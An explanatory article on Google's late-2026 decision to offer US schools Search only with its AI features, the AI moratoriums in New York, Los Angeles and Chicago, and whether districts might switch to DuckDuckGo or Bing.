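# School districts weigh replacing Google Search with Bing or DuckDuckGo

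## Google in American classrooms and the events of autumn 2026

In November 2026 Google announced that American schools would soon be unable to use its search engine without its artificial intelligence (AI) features. Education officials in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago responded that they might move students to another search engine, such as Microsoft's Bing or DuckDuckGo, which is known mainly for privacy. Two months earlier, New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, had restricted students' use of generative AI, which is software that produces text or images on request. Google's terms conflicted with those restrictions, but students relied on its search engine for much of their schoolwork.

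### Chromebooks, Classroom and the school-managed account

According to Scientific American, 88 percent of American public schools give every student a device such as a laptop or tablet. The most common student laptop is the Chromebook, a low-cost computer that runs Google's operating system and does nearly everything through Google's browser, Chrome. Searches typed into Chrome's address bar go to Google Search unless an administrator has chosen a different default.

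Teachers usually post assignments in Google Classroom, a website and app where students also hand in their work. Essays and notes go into Google Docs. Google Classroom has more than 150 million student and teacher users worldwide, according to SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026). *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, calls Google the dominant provider of education technology in American classrooms.

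Students use these products through a school-managed account, a Google account that the school creates for them. The school's administrators decide which Google services work on it. Google's instructions to administrators, *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*, list Search among the "additional services", which also include Maps, News and Translate. A school can therefore switch Search off and keep Classroom and Docs running.

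New York City's schools rely heavily on Google. Gould (2026) reported in *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI* that city officials count 1.3 million Chromebooks, with about 500,000 assigned to students and another 800,000 held by schools. The city's figures imply an enrollment of just under 900,000, so it has considerably more Chromebooks than students. Kelly Clancy, a parent who campaigns for a total ban on AI in the city's schools, told Gould that disentangling the system from Google entirely would be "incredibly difficult." Her view is more credible because she has good reason to want the break to look easy.

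### One homework question, three AI products

Three Google products come up repeatedly in the dispute, and people often confuse them. Suppose a seventh grader has to write a paragraph on why the moon has phases and types that question into Google.

The student would probably find an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI, at the top of the results page. It might explain in a few sentences that the sun always lights half of the moon and that our view of the lit half changes as the moon goes around the Earth. Ordinary links to an encyclopedia or a space agency would appear below it. The student did not ask for a summary, and could finish the assignment without opening any links.

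AI Mode is a part of Google Search in which the user converses with an AI instead of reading a list of links. The same question would produce a longer answer there, with a box for the next message. The student could then ask how an eclipse differs from a new moon and learn from the reply, or ask for the answer to be rewritten as one paragraph at a seventh-grade level and copy it.

Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and a separate chatbot app. The student has to leave the search page to use the app. It would also answer the question about the moon, then draft the paragraph or write a practice quiz on request. Schools can also have a version inside Google Classroom, where the chatbot appears next to the assignment.

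For administrators, the practical difference is what the school can turn off. A schools spokesperson told Gould that by early November New York had disabled the Gemini chatbot and AI Mode on the Chromebooks it issues to students. AI Overviews still appeared, and the city was asking Google to disable them.

### Gemini in Classroom, August 2026

Until August 2026, Google turned on Gemini in Classroom by default only for students aged 18 and over. It then extended this default to students of every age, on the web from August 10 and on mobile devices from August 17. The exact dates come from SmarterArticles, a blog; ABC News also reports that the change happened in August.

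The change applied to students of every age, but only where a school had already given them the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, another of Google's AI tools, according to Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*. Students in those schools found a new tab in Classroom that offered help with schoolwork and could generate quizzes, study guides, flashcards and images. Google also said that students would be able to ask the AI about the materials their teacher had posted.

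Administrators were angry largely about the timing. Several learned of the change only after Google had made it. SmarterArticles quotes Derek Moore, chief technology officer of the Palo Alto school district in California, as saying, "It feels like we're the last to know." Administrators did have one earlier signal. Common Sense Media notes that Google had announced the same default for the start of the 2025 school year but did not go through with it, so a school could reasonably have concluded that Google had dropped the plan.

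Opinion inside schools was more mixed than the complaints suggest. One educator in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) feared that teachers would lose their creativity and professional judgment. Another pointed out that nearly all of his students already had the tool on their phones. This limits every measure described below, because settings on a school account do not apply when a student uses a personal account on a phone.

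### The September moratoriums

Within weeks, New York and Los Angeles both temporarily banned student use of generative AI. Los Angeles had also banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York followed shortly after, but by the summer of 2023 leaders in both cities were moving toward looser rules, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* in Tech Policy Press. At the federal level, the US Department of Education told schools in August 2026 that limits on devices were ultimately a local decision, K-12 Dive reported.

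Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels announced the written terms of New York's moratorium on September 2. For the 2026–27 school year, schools may not use software that puts generative AI in front of students from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). There are exceptions for assistive technology that students with disabilities need and for tools that support students who are learning English.

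High schools face limits on AI rather than a ban. Every high school student takes two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Up to 50,000 of them may also join one of five pilots, each built around an approved tool. Pilots run in at most five classes per school, with a trained teacher supervising. Students spend little time on the tools; they use Quill, a reading and writing program, for no more than 15 minutes a week. Career courses such as computer science may use AI where the work requires it.

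The city prohibits companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in all grades. It also blocks general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude throughout the school system, according to *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC. Hidalgo counts more than 38 classroom programs that the city has dropped or is stripping of their AI features. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade.

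The same New York policy also limits screen time. Students through second grade get no individual screen time in class, so the question of which search engine they use there hardly arises. The recommended daily maximum is 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8.

On September 2, at the first meeting of the Los Angeles school board's new AI committee, district staff said that generative AI was already unavailable to all students on district devices. Senior administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June board vote to cut screen time, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches on the spot. Board member Nick Melvoin did not object to the rule but was uneasy that the board had never authorized it.

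The public notice of that meeting, the LAUSD Board of Education's *Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee* (2026), does not give the ban's terms, so the details here come from what officials told the committee and reporters. The ban covers all grades, but teachers may still use AI. It replaced a rule that let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons on digital citizenship and reviewed the district's policy on responsible use. The ban's duration is a little unclear. Blume reports that officials described it both as a measure for the current school year and as one in force until further notice, while a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that it was for the 2026–27 school year.

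The district enforces the ban with a web filter, software that blocks or alters pages on student devices. On Chromebooks the filter is Lightspeed, which blocks any site or app it classes as an AI tool. According to Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, the block also works on a student's own computer, but only while the student is signed in to a district profile. Dale reports that the ban affects about 378,000 students, while ABC News gives the district's enrollment as half a million.

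Some people who welcomed the moratoriums had doubts about their scale. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, told Education Week (2026) that a pause might give people time to work out what a safe AI product for schools would look like. But Jones would prefer to let schools or communities decide than to have a single mandate cover a district the size of New York or Los Angeles.

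Both cities' rules left a gap around search. New York's written terms do not mention search engines, but the city defines generative AI, in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, as AI that creates new text, images or other content in response to a user's instructions, and an AI Overview fits that definition fairly well. In Los Angeles, the filter sorted websites by category and presumably classed Google's results page as a search engine, not an AI tool. That would explain why AI Overviews stayed on student screens there for more than two months after the ban became public.

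### November and early December

Google's announcement came at this point, and the rest followed within a month.

- November 3: Google says that Search and its Gemini services will be off by default for students from kindergarten through twelfth grade (K-12), starting early in 2027, and offers no setting for Search without AI.
- The same week: the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sue Google, alleging that she made plans to end her life after interacting with AI Mode.
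- By November 6: Mamdani has accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into public schools, and city education officials are seeking talks with the company, Gould reports.
- November 13 to 16: parents raise the matter with the Los Angeles board's AI committee on a Friday, and by Monday AI Overviews have gone from district devices.
- November 18: the New York Times reports that New York, Los Angeles and Chicago are weighing other search engines, a report that Rubin, in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI*, takes up the next day.
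- By November 22: DuckDuckGo is offering schools a version of its search page without AI that they can set as the default, according to אדלסון (2026), in *המרד נגד גוגל מתרחב*, a report in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet.
- December 1: opposition is growing among district leaders and policymakers, writes Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, but no district is known to have completed a switch.

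Google's change is due in the middle of the school year that both moratoriums cover. New York has asked an advisory coalition of parents, educators, students and outside experts for recommendations by April 2027, and the Los Angeles committee has until the end of the school year to deliver its own. Unless Google delays, both districts will have to decide what to do about search before they have settled their positions on AI. If a district does nothing in the meantime, Google Search will be turned off by default on its student accounts.

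## Google's case for offering schools search only with AI

Google presented the change as a concession to schools after the complaints in August. Chris Phillips, the company's vice president and general manager for education, announced it on November 3.

### What administrators can turn on

In *Designing responsible AI for learning*, Phillips (2026) named four products that will be off for K-12 student accounts until a school's administrators turn them on: Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. Phillips wrote that Google had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and wanted school leaders to use AI in classrooms "as they see fit." Schwartz (2026) reproduced much of Phillips's post in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*.

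In a clarification on X the same day, Google said schools had asked for finer control over AI and could turn on one, two or all of Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search, according to HelenTech, a Japanese site that covers Chromebooks (*Google、小中高校の生徒アカウントで Gemini と Google 検索を管理者が許可するまでオフに*, 2026). Google described this as "more choice, not less" (Rogelberg, *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, Fortune, 2026).

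A school can refuse the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook and still have Google Search, but it cannot have Search without the AI built into it. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) correctly reports that schools will lose Search if they don't want AI Overviews to appear when students search. Some other coverage made the condition sound broader. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) reported that schools would lose Search if they declined tools "such as Classroom and Notebook," but Google's list includes only the Gemini features inside Classroom, not Classroom itself. TechSpot's *Google says schools that ban AI will also lose search* (2026) reported that schools would need to "fully embrace" Google's AI services.

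| What the school wants | Can it have this? | What students see when they search with Google |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four products | Yes, by doing nothing | A message that Search is not available |
| Gemini or Gemini Notebook, but not Search | Yes | The same message |
| Search, but not Gemini or Gemini Notebook | Yes | Links, AI Overviews and AI Mode, with Guided Learning for some homework questions once Google has introduced it |
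| All of them | Yes | The same as in the row above |
| Search with links only | No | – |

It is less clear how much control a school will have over the AI in Search. Guided Learning is Google's name for AI that coaches a student through a problem instead of answering it. According to HelenTech, Google clarified that guided help will be available to schools within AI Mode and AI Overviews, which could mean that a school chooses between that and the ordinary AI features. According to the blog post, however, Google's systems decide when a student needs coaching. Neither HelenTech nor Schwartz mentions a setting that would replace every AI answer with coaching.

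The new rule may also take away a control that some districts already have. Rogelberg reports that schools won't be able to disable AI Mode or AI Overviews. If so, New York, which has already turned off AI Mode, would have to turn it back on to keep Search. That is hard to reconcile with "more choice, not less."

Google has promised schools more details "in the coming months," before the change takes effect. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, gives the timing as early next year. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026) noted on November 6 that Google had not set a date. HelenTech found no information on whether the rule will apply outside the United States, but thinks it will probably reach Japan because Google made its earlier Gemini changes worldwide.

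Phillips told the New York Times that where Search is off, students will "see a message from their school that indicates it's not available." Students may well assume from this that the school alone made the decision.

### How Guided Learning in Search is meant to work

Users of the Gemini app can already choose Guided Learning, in which the AI responds with open-ended questions and step-by-step explanations. Google's *AI and learning* describes the aim as helping people "unearth the answer instead of just giving it away."

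Google released a version for Classroom worldwide on November 3. A teacher assigns a Guided Learning activity, and each student works through it alone with the AI, using the class's materials. HelenTech reports that the teacher can see in real time where the class needs help.

In Search, students can get guided homework help without anyone assigning it and without having to ask for it. When a student signed in to a school-managed account types or pastes something into the search box, Google's systems check whether it is a request for "certain types of homework help." If they classify it as one, Search shows prompts for working through the problem instead of the answer. Phillips gave two examples: a complex physics problem pasted into the box and a request for help writing a book report.

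Suppose the physics problem is to find how high a ball will go if thrown straight up at 12 meters per second. An ordinary AI answer would include the formula, the calculation and the result, about 7.3 meters. A guided response might start with the question of how fast the ball is moving at the top of its flight. Once the student works out that the speed there is zero, the next question might be which equation connects speed, height and gravity. The student would still have to do the calculation.

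Homework can be difficult to recognize. The wording of a pasted physics problem or a request for help with a book report makes it easy to identify, but a seventh grader who types "why does the moon have phases" could be copying from a worksheet or just be curious. If Google treats the question as homework, a curious child gets a lesson instead of a quick answer, but if it doesn't, the AI Overview supplies most of the paragraph that a teacher wanted the student to write. Google has not promised to catch every schoolwork question, and short factual ones contain very little information about why the student is asking.

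Google planned to begin with a pilot in selected US schools later in November, gather educators' feedback and then expand to other districts over the following months. That feedback would not measure what students learn. On this timetable, many districts could also have to decide about Search before their own teachers have seen the guided version in use.

### The argument for search with AI

Phillips explained the all-or-nothing rule to the New York Times by saying that "Search and AI are deeply integrated." Whether Google could separate them is in dispute. If it can't, a promise to ask schools before giving students AI has to cover Search too, because leaving Search on would show AI Overviews to children whose schools hadn't approved them.

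This is close to what some administrators had asked for. James O'Hagan, who oversees digital equity, innovation and libraries for the Glendale-River Hills district in Wisconsin, objected to the way Google had been introducing AI. "The default should be requiring permission, not automatic adoption," he said, as quoted by SmarterArticles. CBS News reports that Google had also surveyed administrators and teachers. The claim that schools wanted control is therefore easy to believe. They are getting that control for Gemini, but only a single switch for Search.

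Google's other argument, which predates the dispute, is about learning. *AI and the Future of Learning*, a Google paper by Gomes, Phillips and colleagues (2025), argued that AI could support teachers and adapt lessons to each student, but acknowledged that it also brought "urgent challenges and unknowns." A page of links can do little for a student stuck on a physics problem at nine in the evening, who may copy a worked solution or give up. A well-designed AI could ask what she has tried and help her find the step she missed. On this view, schools would do better to insist on a good AI tutor than on plain links.

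A review of emerging research by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, offers some independent support for this. *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) concluded that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use. When students simply hand tasks to it, their work improves but they show no real gains in learning.

According to the same review, students can get much of this technology free and mostly use it where schools have no control. Google can fairly argue that schools are choosing between AI that coaches students at school and AI that does their homework for them elsewhere.

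Educators who want students taught to use AI also argue that students who see AI summaries everywhere except at school may never have a teacher beside them when a summary is wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute, found that many students used AI tools while AI courses and teacher training remained limited. It also found that governments, including the US government, were pushing to add AI literacy to the curriculum. New York accepts part of this argument, since it requires lessons on AI for every high school student. But the argument only supports lessons, and a teacher can show a class a bad AI Overview and explain what is wrong with it without having one appear above every search a nine-year-old makes.

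The OECD's conclusion also fits Guided Learning much better than the terms Google is offering. As announced, Guided Learning covers only some kinds of homework help. For everything else, a school that turns on Search accepts the ordinary AI Overviews and AI Mode, which give students the answer directly. The OECD says that kind of help can improve an assignment without teaching the student anything.

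### The option schools did not get

Google's critics reply that it has not offered what districts with AI restrictions need, which is search without AI. In *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, a guide for teachers, education writer Ross (2026) says that separate switches for each product do not solve the problem with Search. At the November 13 meeting of the Los Angeles school board's AI committee, board member Kelly Gonez called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage," according to Merod.

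Even if Guided Learning turns out to be excellent, that would not explain why Google can't also offer schools a page of links.

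## The case made by New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and parents' groups

Officials in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago want that page of links for their students. New York has asked Google for it. Los Angeles has produced something close to it by filtering Google's results page, and Chicago is trying to do the same. New York and Chicago have said publicly that they will look at other search engines if they cannot get it.

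### New York

Mayor Zohran Mamdani responded on X within days, writing that "no corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children," Gould reports. He added that public schools exist for their students, not for the profit margins of "Big Tech."

The school system was more careful at first. Its spokesperson, Nicole Brownstein, said officials were still working out what the policy would mean for search and were contacting Google. Later in the month, Chancellor Kamar Samuels said the city would examine other search options if Google did not reconsider. He also rejected what he called a false choice, according to אדלסון. Samuels did not commit to switching and gave no date, though Google's change early in 2027 will leave him little time.

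Mamdani appointed Samuels, so the two would probably decide on a switch together. The Panel for Educational Policy votes on the school system's contracts, so it would have a say if a new search engine required one. If the replacement were free and needed no contract, Samuels's staff could perhaps change the default themselves, much as they turned off AI Mode.

### Los Angeles

On November 9, the Los Angeles district was still reviewing Google's announcement, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026). Four days later, at the school board's AI committee, board member Kelly Gonez accused Google of holding districts hostage and argued that the company was reacting to the moratoriums. "The timing is not coincidental," she said, as Merod reports. She said the two largest districts had taken a stand to protect students from AI, and one of the largest technology companies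 had then told them they must have it. She called it unacceptable for vendors to try to override the districts.

The dates fit her account and Google's equally well, because the company says it was answering complaints about the Gemini change in August. Her point about vendors holds whatever Google's motive was, since the terms affect a district the same way.

Members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a parents' group that campaigns for limits on screen time, spoke at the same meeting. By the following Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from district devices. The district made no announcement, and the group found out by asking parents to send videos of their children's laptop screens. "It was the talk of the playground," Bridie Lee, one of the group's leaders, told the Associated Press in a report that ABC News published. The district then confirmed in a statement that it had temporarily suspended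 AI Overviews so that what students see is "age-appropriate and safe." Lee did not know how the district had removed the feature or how long the suspension would last.

The statement set no condition for Google like those set by New York and Chicago, although Los Angeles is also considering other search engines, according to אדלסון. It is unclear who would decide whether to switch. The elected board can instruct staff, but senior administrators imposed the AI ban in September without a board vote. Nick Melvoin, the board member who was uneasy about that, would have more reason to object if staff replaced the search engine that students use every day. The board's AI committee might be the natural place to decide, but it will not report until months after Google's change.

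### Chicago

Chicago Public Schools, the country's fourth-largest public school system, had blocked generative AI tools on student accounts by November 10, according to CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account*. A spokesperson said the district was "actively exploring all options to independently suppress" AI Overviews and would "look to other search solutions" if it could not give students Google's search engine without AI.

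Chicago would rather keep Google Search and remove the AI, though the headline of the TechSpot article that carried this statement, *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026), makes its position sound more drastic. New York's Samuels will look elsewhere if Google refuses to change its terms, whereas Chicago will do so if its own technicians can't remove the AI. Chicago could therefore stay with Google even if the company never changes its terms.

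Ed Wagner, the district's chief information officer, told a committee of the Chicago Board of Education on December 3 that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then use them across the district to block AI summaries. He was answering board member Karen Zaccor, according to *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026). Wagner also said his office had begun to look into other search engines and was "already having some conversations with some of the folks out there," but he named no company.

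If the filters work, Chicago will have the AI-free page it wanted, at least for the winter. Early in 2027, it would have to turn Search on under Google's terms, which include AI, and then keep removing that AI. That may be why Wagner is also talking to other companies.

A new school board, elected in November, will oversee that decision when it takes office in January. In September, News From The States reported that about half the candidates had signed a pledge calling for a three-year moratorium on generative AI in public school classrooms. Some of the signers presumably lost, and a pledge is easy to sign during a campaign, but the new board may well want to go further than the current administration. The administration has blocked AI tools but, as of Kelleher's report, had said nothing about a moratorium.

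*Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026) reported on November 9 that about 30 parents, educators and students had demonstrated outside Google's office in the West Loop. Reese Mackey, a high school junior, said students were owed lessons and feedback from the people the district had hired, not from "a bot whose only job is to be a yes man." This objection goes beyond search, since it would apply just as much to a good AI tutor.

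### Whether a supplier may undo a school's decision

The officials' argument is mostly about authority. Voters, or officials they elect, choose the people who run public schools, and those people are responsible for what students use in class. New York and Los Angeles used that authority to keep generative AI away from many or all of their students. Under Google's terms, they can keep using its search engine only if they allow some of that AI back in. If they accepted, a company that answers to its shareholders would have partly reversed a public decision.

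Google replies that schools remain in charge. A school that wants no AI has "the choice to not have Search on at all," Chris Phillips said at a briefing in early November, according to LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026). That is literally true, so the disagreement is now about whether a school can realistically do without Google Search. Carrillo notes that even campaigners who want less technology in schools accept that losing Search would cause problems for teachers.

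The officials' two main statements are in tension. Mamdani's charge that Google is forcing AI on schools is strongest if they have no alternative, while Samuels's warning that the city may look elsewhere is strongest if another search engine would do nearly as well. If switching is easy, Google's terms are an annoyance, and "force" is too strong a word. Both statements may be partly true, since אדלסון suggests that a change could be simple for a student looking something up and much harder for the staff who manage thousands of devices and accounts.

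The districts have a much better case against sudden changes to Search than against Google's general right to design it. Google could object that suppliers always decide what goes into their products. A district that buys a biology textbook cannot insist on an edition that omits a chapter. But the textbook stays as it was when the district approved it, while Google can add a feature to Search overnight, after teachers have built their lessons around the older version.

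Naveed Hasan, who sits on New York's Panel for Educational Policy, told Gould that the city should rethink its technology contracts and consider terms that would stop a company from changing software the schools have already paid for unless the city agrees.

Under such a clause, Google would have had to ask the city before turning on Gemini in Classroom for younger students in August, and the city could have refused. A clause limited to Google's main products might not have stopped the November change to Search, because Google treats Search as an additional service, separate from Classroom and Docs. The clause would also protect a district only until its contract ran out, when Google could offer new terms. A system as large as New York's has some hope of getting Google to sign such a clause, but a district with a few thousand students has very little.

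The officials and parents who object to Google's terms disagree about who should decide instead. In Los Angeles, administrators acted and the elected board heard about it afterwards. Some campaigners want a total ban, which would leave schools and teachers no choice. In the South Huntington district on Long Island, technology director Marlee Rice wants teachers to choose when their classes use Gemini. She objects to a setting that, once on, gives students the tool "whenever, wherever," as Mongelli (2026) reports in *Google says schools must use AI or lose search*.

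### AI-free Google Search, another search engine, or no Google

Reports often treat three different demands as one. The Associated Press story opens with districts considering dropping Google products entirely unless the company gives them a permanent way to bypass its AI. The New York and Chicago officials quoted above spoke only about search. Gould writes that parents and educators who oppose AI want the city to cut ties with Google and invest in other search engines. A school could easily switch search engines without cutting ties with Google, and its students would go on using Chromebooks, Docs and Classroom.

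Most of the officials would prefer Google Search without AI, which would let teachers keep the search engine they know and districts keep their rules. Alex Bores, a New York State assemblymember who recently co-founded an advocacy group for AI safety and regulation, wants this too. He told Gould that Google could offer the option, at least for children, and called its refusal a "profit maximizing" choice. Jodi Carreon, who runs Schools Beyond Screens, a national parents' group, was excited to read that Google would let schools turn off AI features, until she learned that schools that did so would also lose Search.

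New York and Chicago see a different search engine as a fallback, but for some parents it is the first choice. Lindsay Berger, who has children aged 13 and 7, founded the Schools Beyond Screens chapter in the North Shore district on Long Island. She told Mongelli that the dangers of AI in schools outweighed the benefits of having Google, and that her group's gut instinct was to "let them use a different search engine."

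Kelly Clancy's coalition in New York, which wants a total ban on AI in the city's schools, has the most ambitious aim. Clancy wants the city to work out how to "wean ourselves off of Google" so that no company can "blackmail" it again. Her three children have to use Google Classroom for homework and remote learning, so she knows how much would have to change. She wants the city to spend less on Google and more on school libraries and books, and to teach children the fundamentals of research. A librarian can teach a class to compare sources with any search engine or none, so that last idea doesn't depend on leaving Google.

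Schools Beyond Screens can't be tied to just one of these demands. Its founder, Lila Byock, accused Google of "bullying" and of trying to keep a "stranglehold on public education," according to LA School Report. She says "educational value — not shareholder value" should determine the technology that students use. A school could follow that principle by filtering Google, replacing its search engine or leaving the company. The Los Angeles group was delighted when the district kept Google Search but removed AI Overviews, while Berger would rather change search engines.

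These differences would matter a great deal if Google agreed to add an off switch for the AI in Search. New York and Chicago would lose their stated reason for looking elsewhere, and most of the political pressure would probably end. Clancy's complaint that schools depend on one company would be as valid as before, but she would lose her most powerful allies.

The public protests have been small. About 50 people rallied outside Google's offices on Washington Street in Manhattan on November 11, according to *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026). The coalition A.I. Moratorium for NYC Schools organized the rally, and people came from groups including Schools Beyond Screens, the Alliance for Quality Education and New York Communities for Change. Pak lists rallies the same day in Chicago, Boulder and Durham, and *Google warned school districts about disabling AI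 mode for its search engine* (Seminera, 2026) also reports one in Massachusetts.

Fifty people cannot show what most of the city's parents think, but organized parents have had far more influence than those numbers suggest. Gould describes New York's moratorium as a major win for parents who oppose AI in classrooms. In Los Angeles, AI Overviews disappeared within three days after parents raised the issue, though the district has not said that this was the reason.

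### Congress and other districts

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Google's chief executive demanding that the company reverse its policy, Carrillo reports. In announcing the letter, his office asked Google to let schools disable AI services without losing access to Search. Most of the district officials want the same thing, and the letter does not support the case for leaving Google. It cannot force Google to act, but by early December parents of school-aged children had also filed a class action over Google's AI in schools, and lawmakers were calling for investigations, according to CBS News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools*.

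Many smaller districts had restricted AI before Google announced its terms. News From The States reports that districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have blocked or limited AI tools, and Carrillo lists Seattle with New York and Los Angeles as districts that recently agreed to a ban. In October the Frederick County school board voted 6–1 to restrict student use of AI from pre-K through twelfth grade, TechSpot reports, weeks after it had allowed older students to try Gemini with a teacher's permission. Board members complained that parents had received too little warning and that teachers could not turn the tool off on students' devices. Google's terms raise the same problem for these districts as for New York.

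The Three Village district on Long Island already uses a separate tool to remove AI features from Google Search. Its technology director, Deidre Rubenstrunk, fears that the tool will stop working under the new terms and that the youngest children will encounter AI before anyone has taught them about it. She told Mongelli that decisions about AI should be "in the hands entirely of the district and education professionals." The district's technology committee planned to review Google's terms in late November.

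Google has partly addressed her worry about young children. A spokesperson told Mongelli that administrators will still be able to turn AI features on or off for specific grades or groups of students. If that applies to Search as a whole, a district could allow it for high school students and block it for second graders, but that would not give the second graders a page of links.

Other Long Island officials are in less of a hurry. Francesco Ianni, superintendent of the Oyster Bay-East Norwich district, said it would be premature to speculate without clear information from Google and direction from the state. Kenneth Bossert, the Great Neck superintendent and president of the New York State Council of School Superintendents, called most of the island's districts cautious but prudent. He thinks schools have to teach responsible use of AI because students will encounter it in daily life anyway.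 A superintendent with that view could still want an off switch, but would have less reason to confront Google.

Some critics like both Google and AI. Hank Thiele, superintendent of an Illinois high school district, has worked with Google's education products for many years and calls the company a great partner. His district adopts technology early, and he wants it to stay on top of AI. But he told Carrillo that the "AI or nothing" approach had not gone over well and might have done "a lot of damage" to the trust Google had built in education. He thinks Google "should have just plainly said, 'Our bad,'" and he expects the company to listen to feedback.

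## What DuckDuckGo and Bing offer schools

Districts have suggested two replacements for Google if it keeps to its terms, DuckDuckGo and Microsoft's Bing. DuckDuckGo already has a free search page without AI answers. Bing shows AI answers by default, and it is unclear whether a school could turn them off for every student.

### DuckDuckGo's pitch

Within a day or so of Google's announcement, DuckDuckGo's founder and chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, shared guidance on how schools can change their default search engine. He also invited schools to contact the company for help, according to News Radio 1450 WILM's *DuckDuckGo Targets Schools Amid Google's AI Policy Shift* (2026), which drew on a TechCrunch report of November 4. Kamyl Bazbaz, the company's chief public affairs officer, called Google's approach monopolistic.

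Bazbaz's charge is close to Mayor Mamdani's, but it comes from a competitor with a lot to gain. In December 2025 DuckDuckGo had 0.78 percent of the search market, against 90.82 percent for Google and 4.03 percent for Bing, according to Statcounter figures in Windows Central's *Is Bing search minus AI better than Google?*

Weinberg has long blamed default settings for that gap. In 2023 he testified at Google's search antitrust trial that "the search defaults are the primary barrier," as Fortune (2023) reported. He said people needed as many as 30 to 50 steps to change the default on all their devices. Google answered that people could switch with a couple of clicks and stayed because its product was better.

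School administrators choose the default search engine for everyone. If New York switched, DuckDuckGo could become the default on up to 1.3 million Chromebooks, and some students would presumably use it at home too. A district may still benefit from the offer, but it should expect DuckDuckGo to make switching sound easy.

The company's growth could also be mistaken for demand from schools. WILM mentioned a reported 30 percent rise in installations of DuckDuckGo's app without giving a date. The rise probably dates from May, when Google announced AI changes to Search at I/O, its annual developer conference. TechRepublic's *DuckDuckGo Makes AI-Free Search Easier To Set as Default* (2026) puts the average rise in US installations at 18.1 percent between May 20 and 25, so the 30 percent figure may be from the best day or may measure something slightly different.

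Weinberg attributed the May increase to Google, which he said was "force-feeding AI with no way to opt out," according to Thurrott's *DuckDuckGo Usage Surges Since Google I/O 26* (2026). The increase came more than five months before Google's announcement about schools, and we can infer very little about what a school district will do from people installing an app on their own phones.

### Where its results and income come from

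DuckDuckGo gets most of its ordinary links from Microsoft's Bing and adds material from other sources, such as maps from Apple. This is why Windows Central could treat DuckDuckGo's no-AI page as a test of "Bing search minus AI." A teacher who found Bing's links poor for classwork will probably not be much happier with DuckDuckGo's.

This also weakens the case for DuckDuckGo as a way to avoid depending on a big technology company. Kelly Clancy wants New York to leave Google, but switching to DuckDuckGo would replace some of that dependence with indirect reliance on Microsoft. If Microsoft changed what it supplies, DuckDuckGo's results could change too, and the school would have no contract with Microsoft.

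DuckDuckGo is free because it carries advertising. The company says it makes its money from "privacy-respecting search ads" and never tracks searches. Microsoft supplies the ads, according to a passage from DuckDuckGo's FAQ quoted in an online discussion. If DuckDuckGo keeps no record of past searches, an ad has to depend on the current one. A student who looks up running shoes for a project on friction might see an ad for shoes, but the search should not affect the ads the student sees next week.

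For a school, that is better than profiling but still means showing children ads during a lesson. MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul* (2026) reports that Kagi, a paid search engine, has no ads and shows AI answers only if the user opts in. Kagi charges $10 a month for unlimited searches. At that consumer price, subscriptions for the 500,000 New York students with an assigned Chromebook would cost the city $5 million a month. Kagi might well give a school system a discount, but it would have to be enormous to compete with free search engines.

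### What the no-AI page removes

DuckDuckGo has two AI features, according to the company: Search Assist, which shows AI-written answers alongside the ordinary results, and Duck.ai, which gives free access to popular chatbots. Search Assist scans the web for relevant material and uses AI to write an answer from what it finds, so it does much the same job as Google's AI Overviews.

Users can turn off both features in the settings. Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to this option when he criticized Google in comments to Gould. For a school, though, a setting that each student controls is a weak safeguard, because students who turn Search Assist off can turn it back on.

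DuckDuckGo's noai.duckduckgo.com, which the company was promoting by January 2026, suits schools better. DuckDuckGo says search there works as it does on the main site, except that all AI features are off and AI-generated images are filtered out by default. A seventh grader who typed in the question about the phases of the moon would get links with no AI summary or chat box, and would have to open and read a page to write the paragraph.

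This is very close to what New York and Chicago want from Google, and it should satisfy New York's moratorium.

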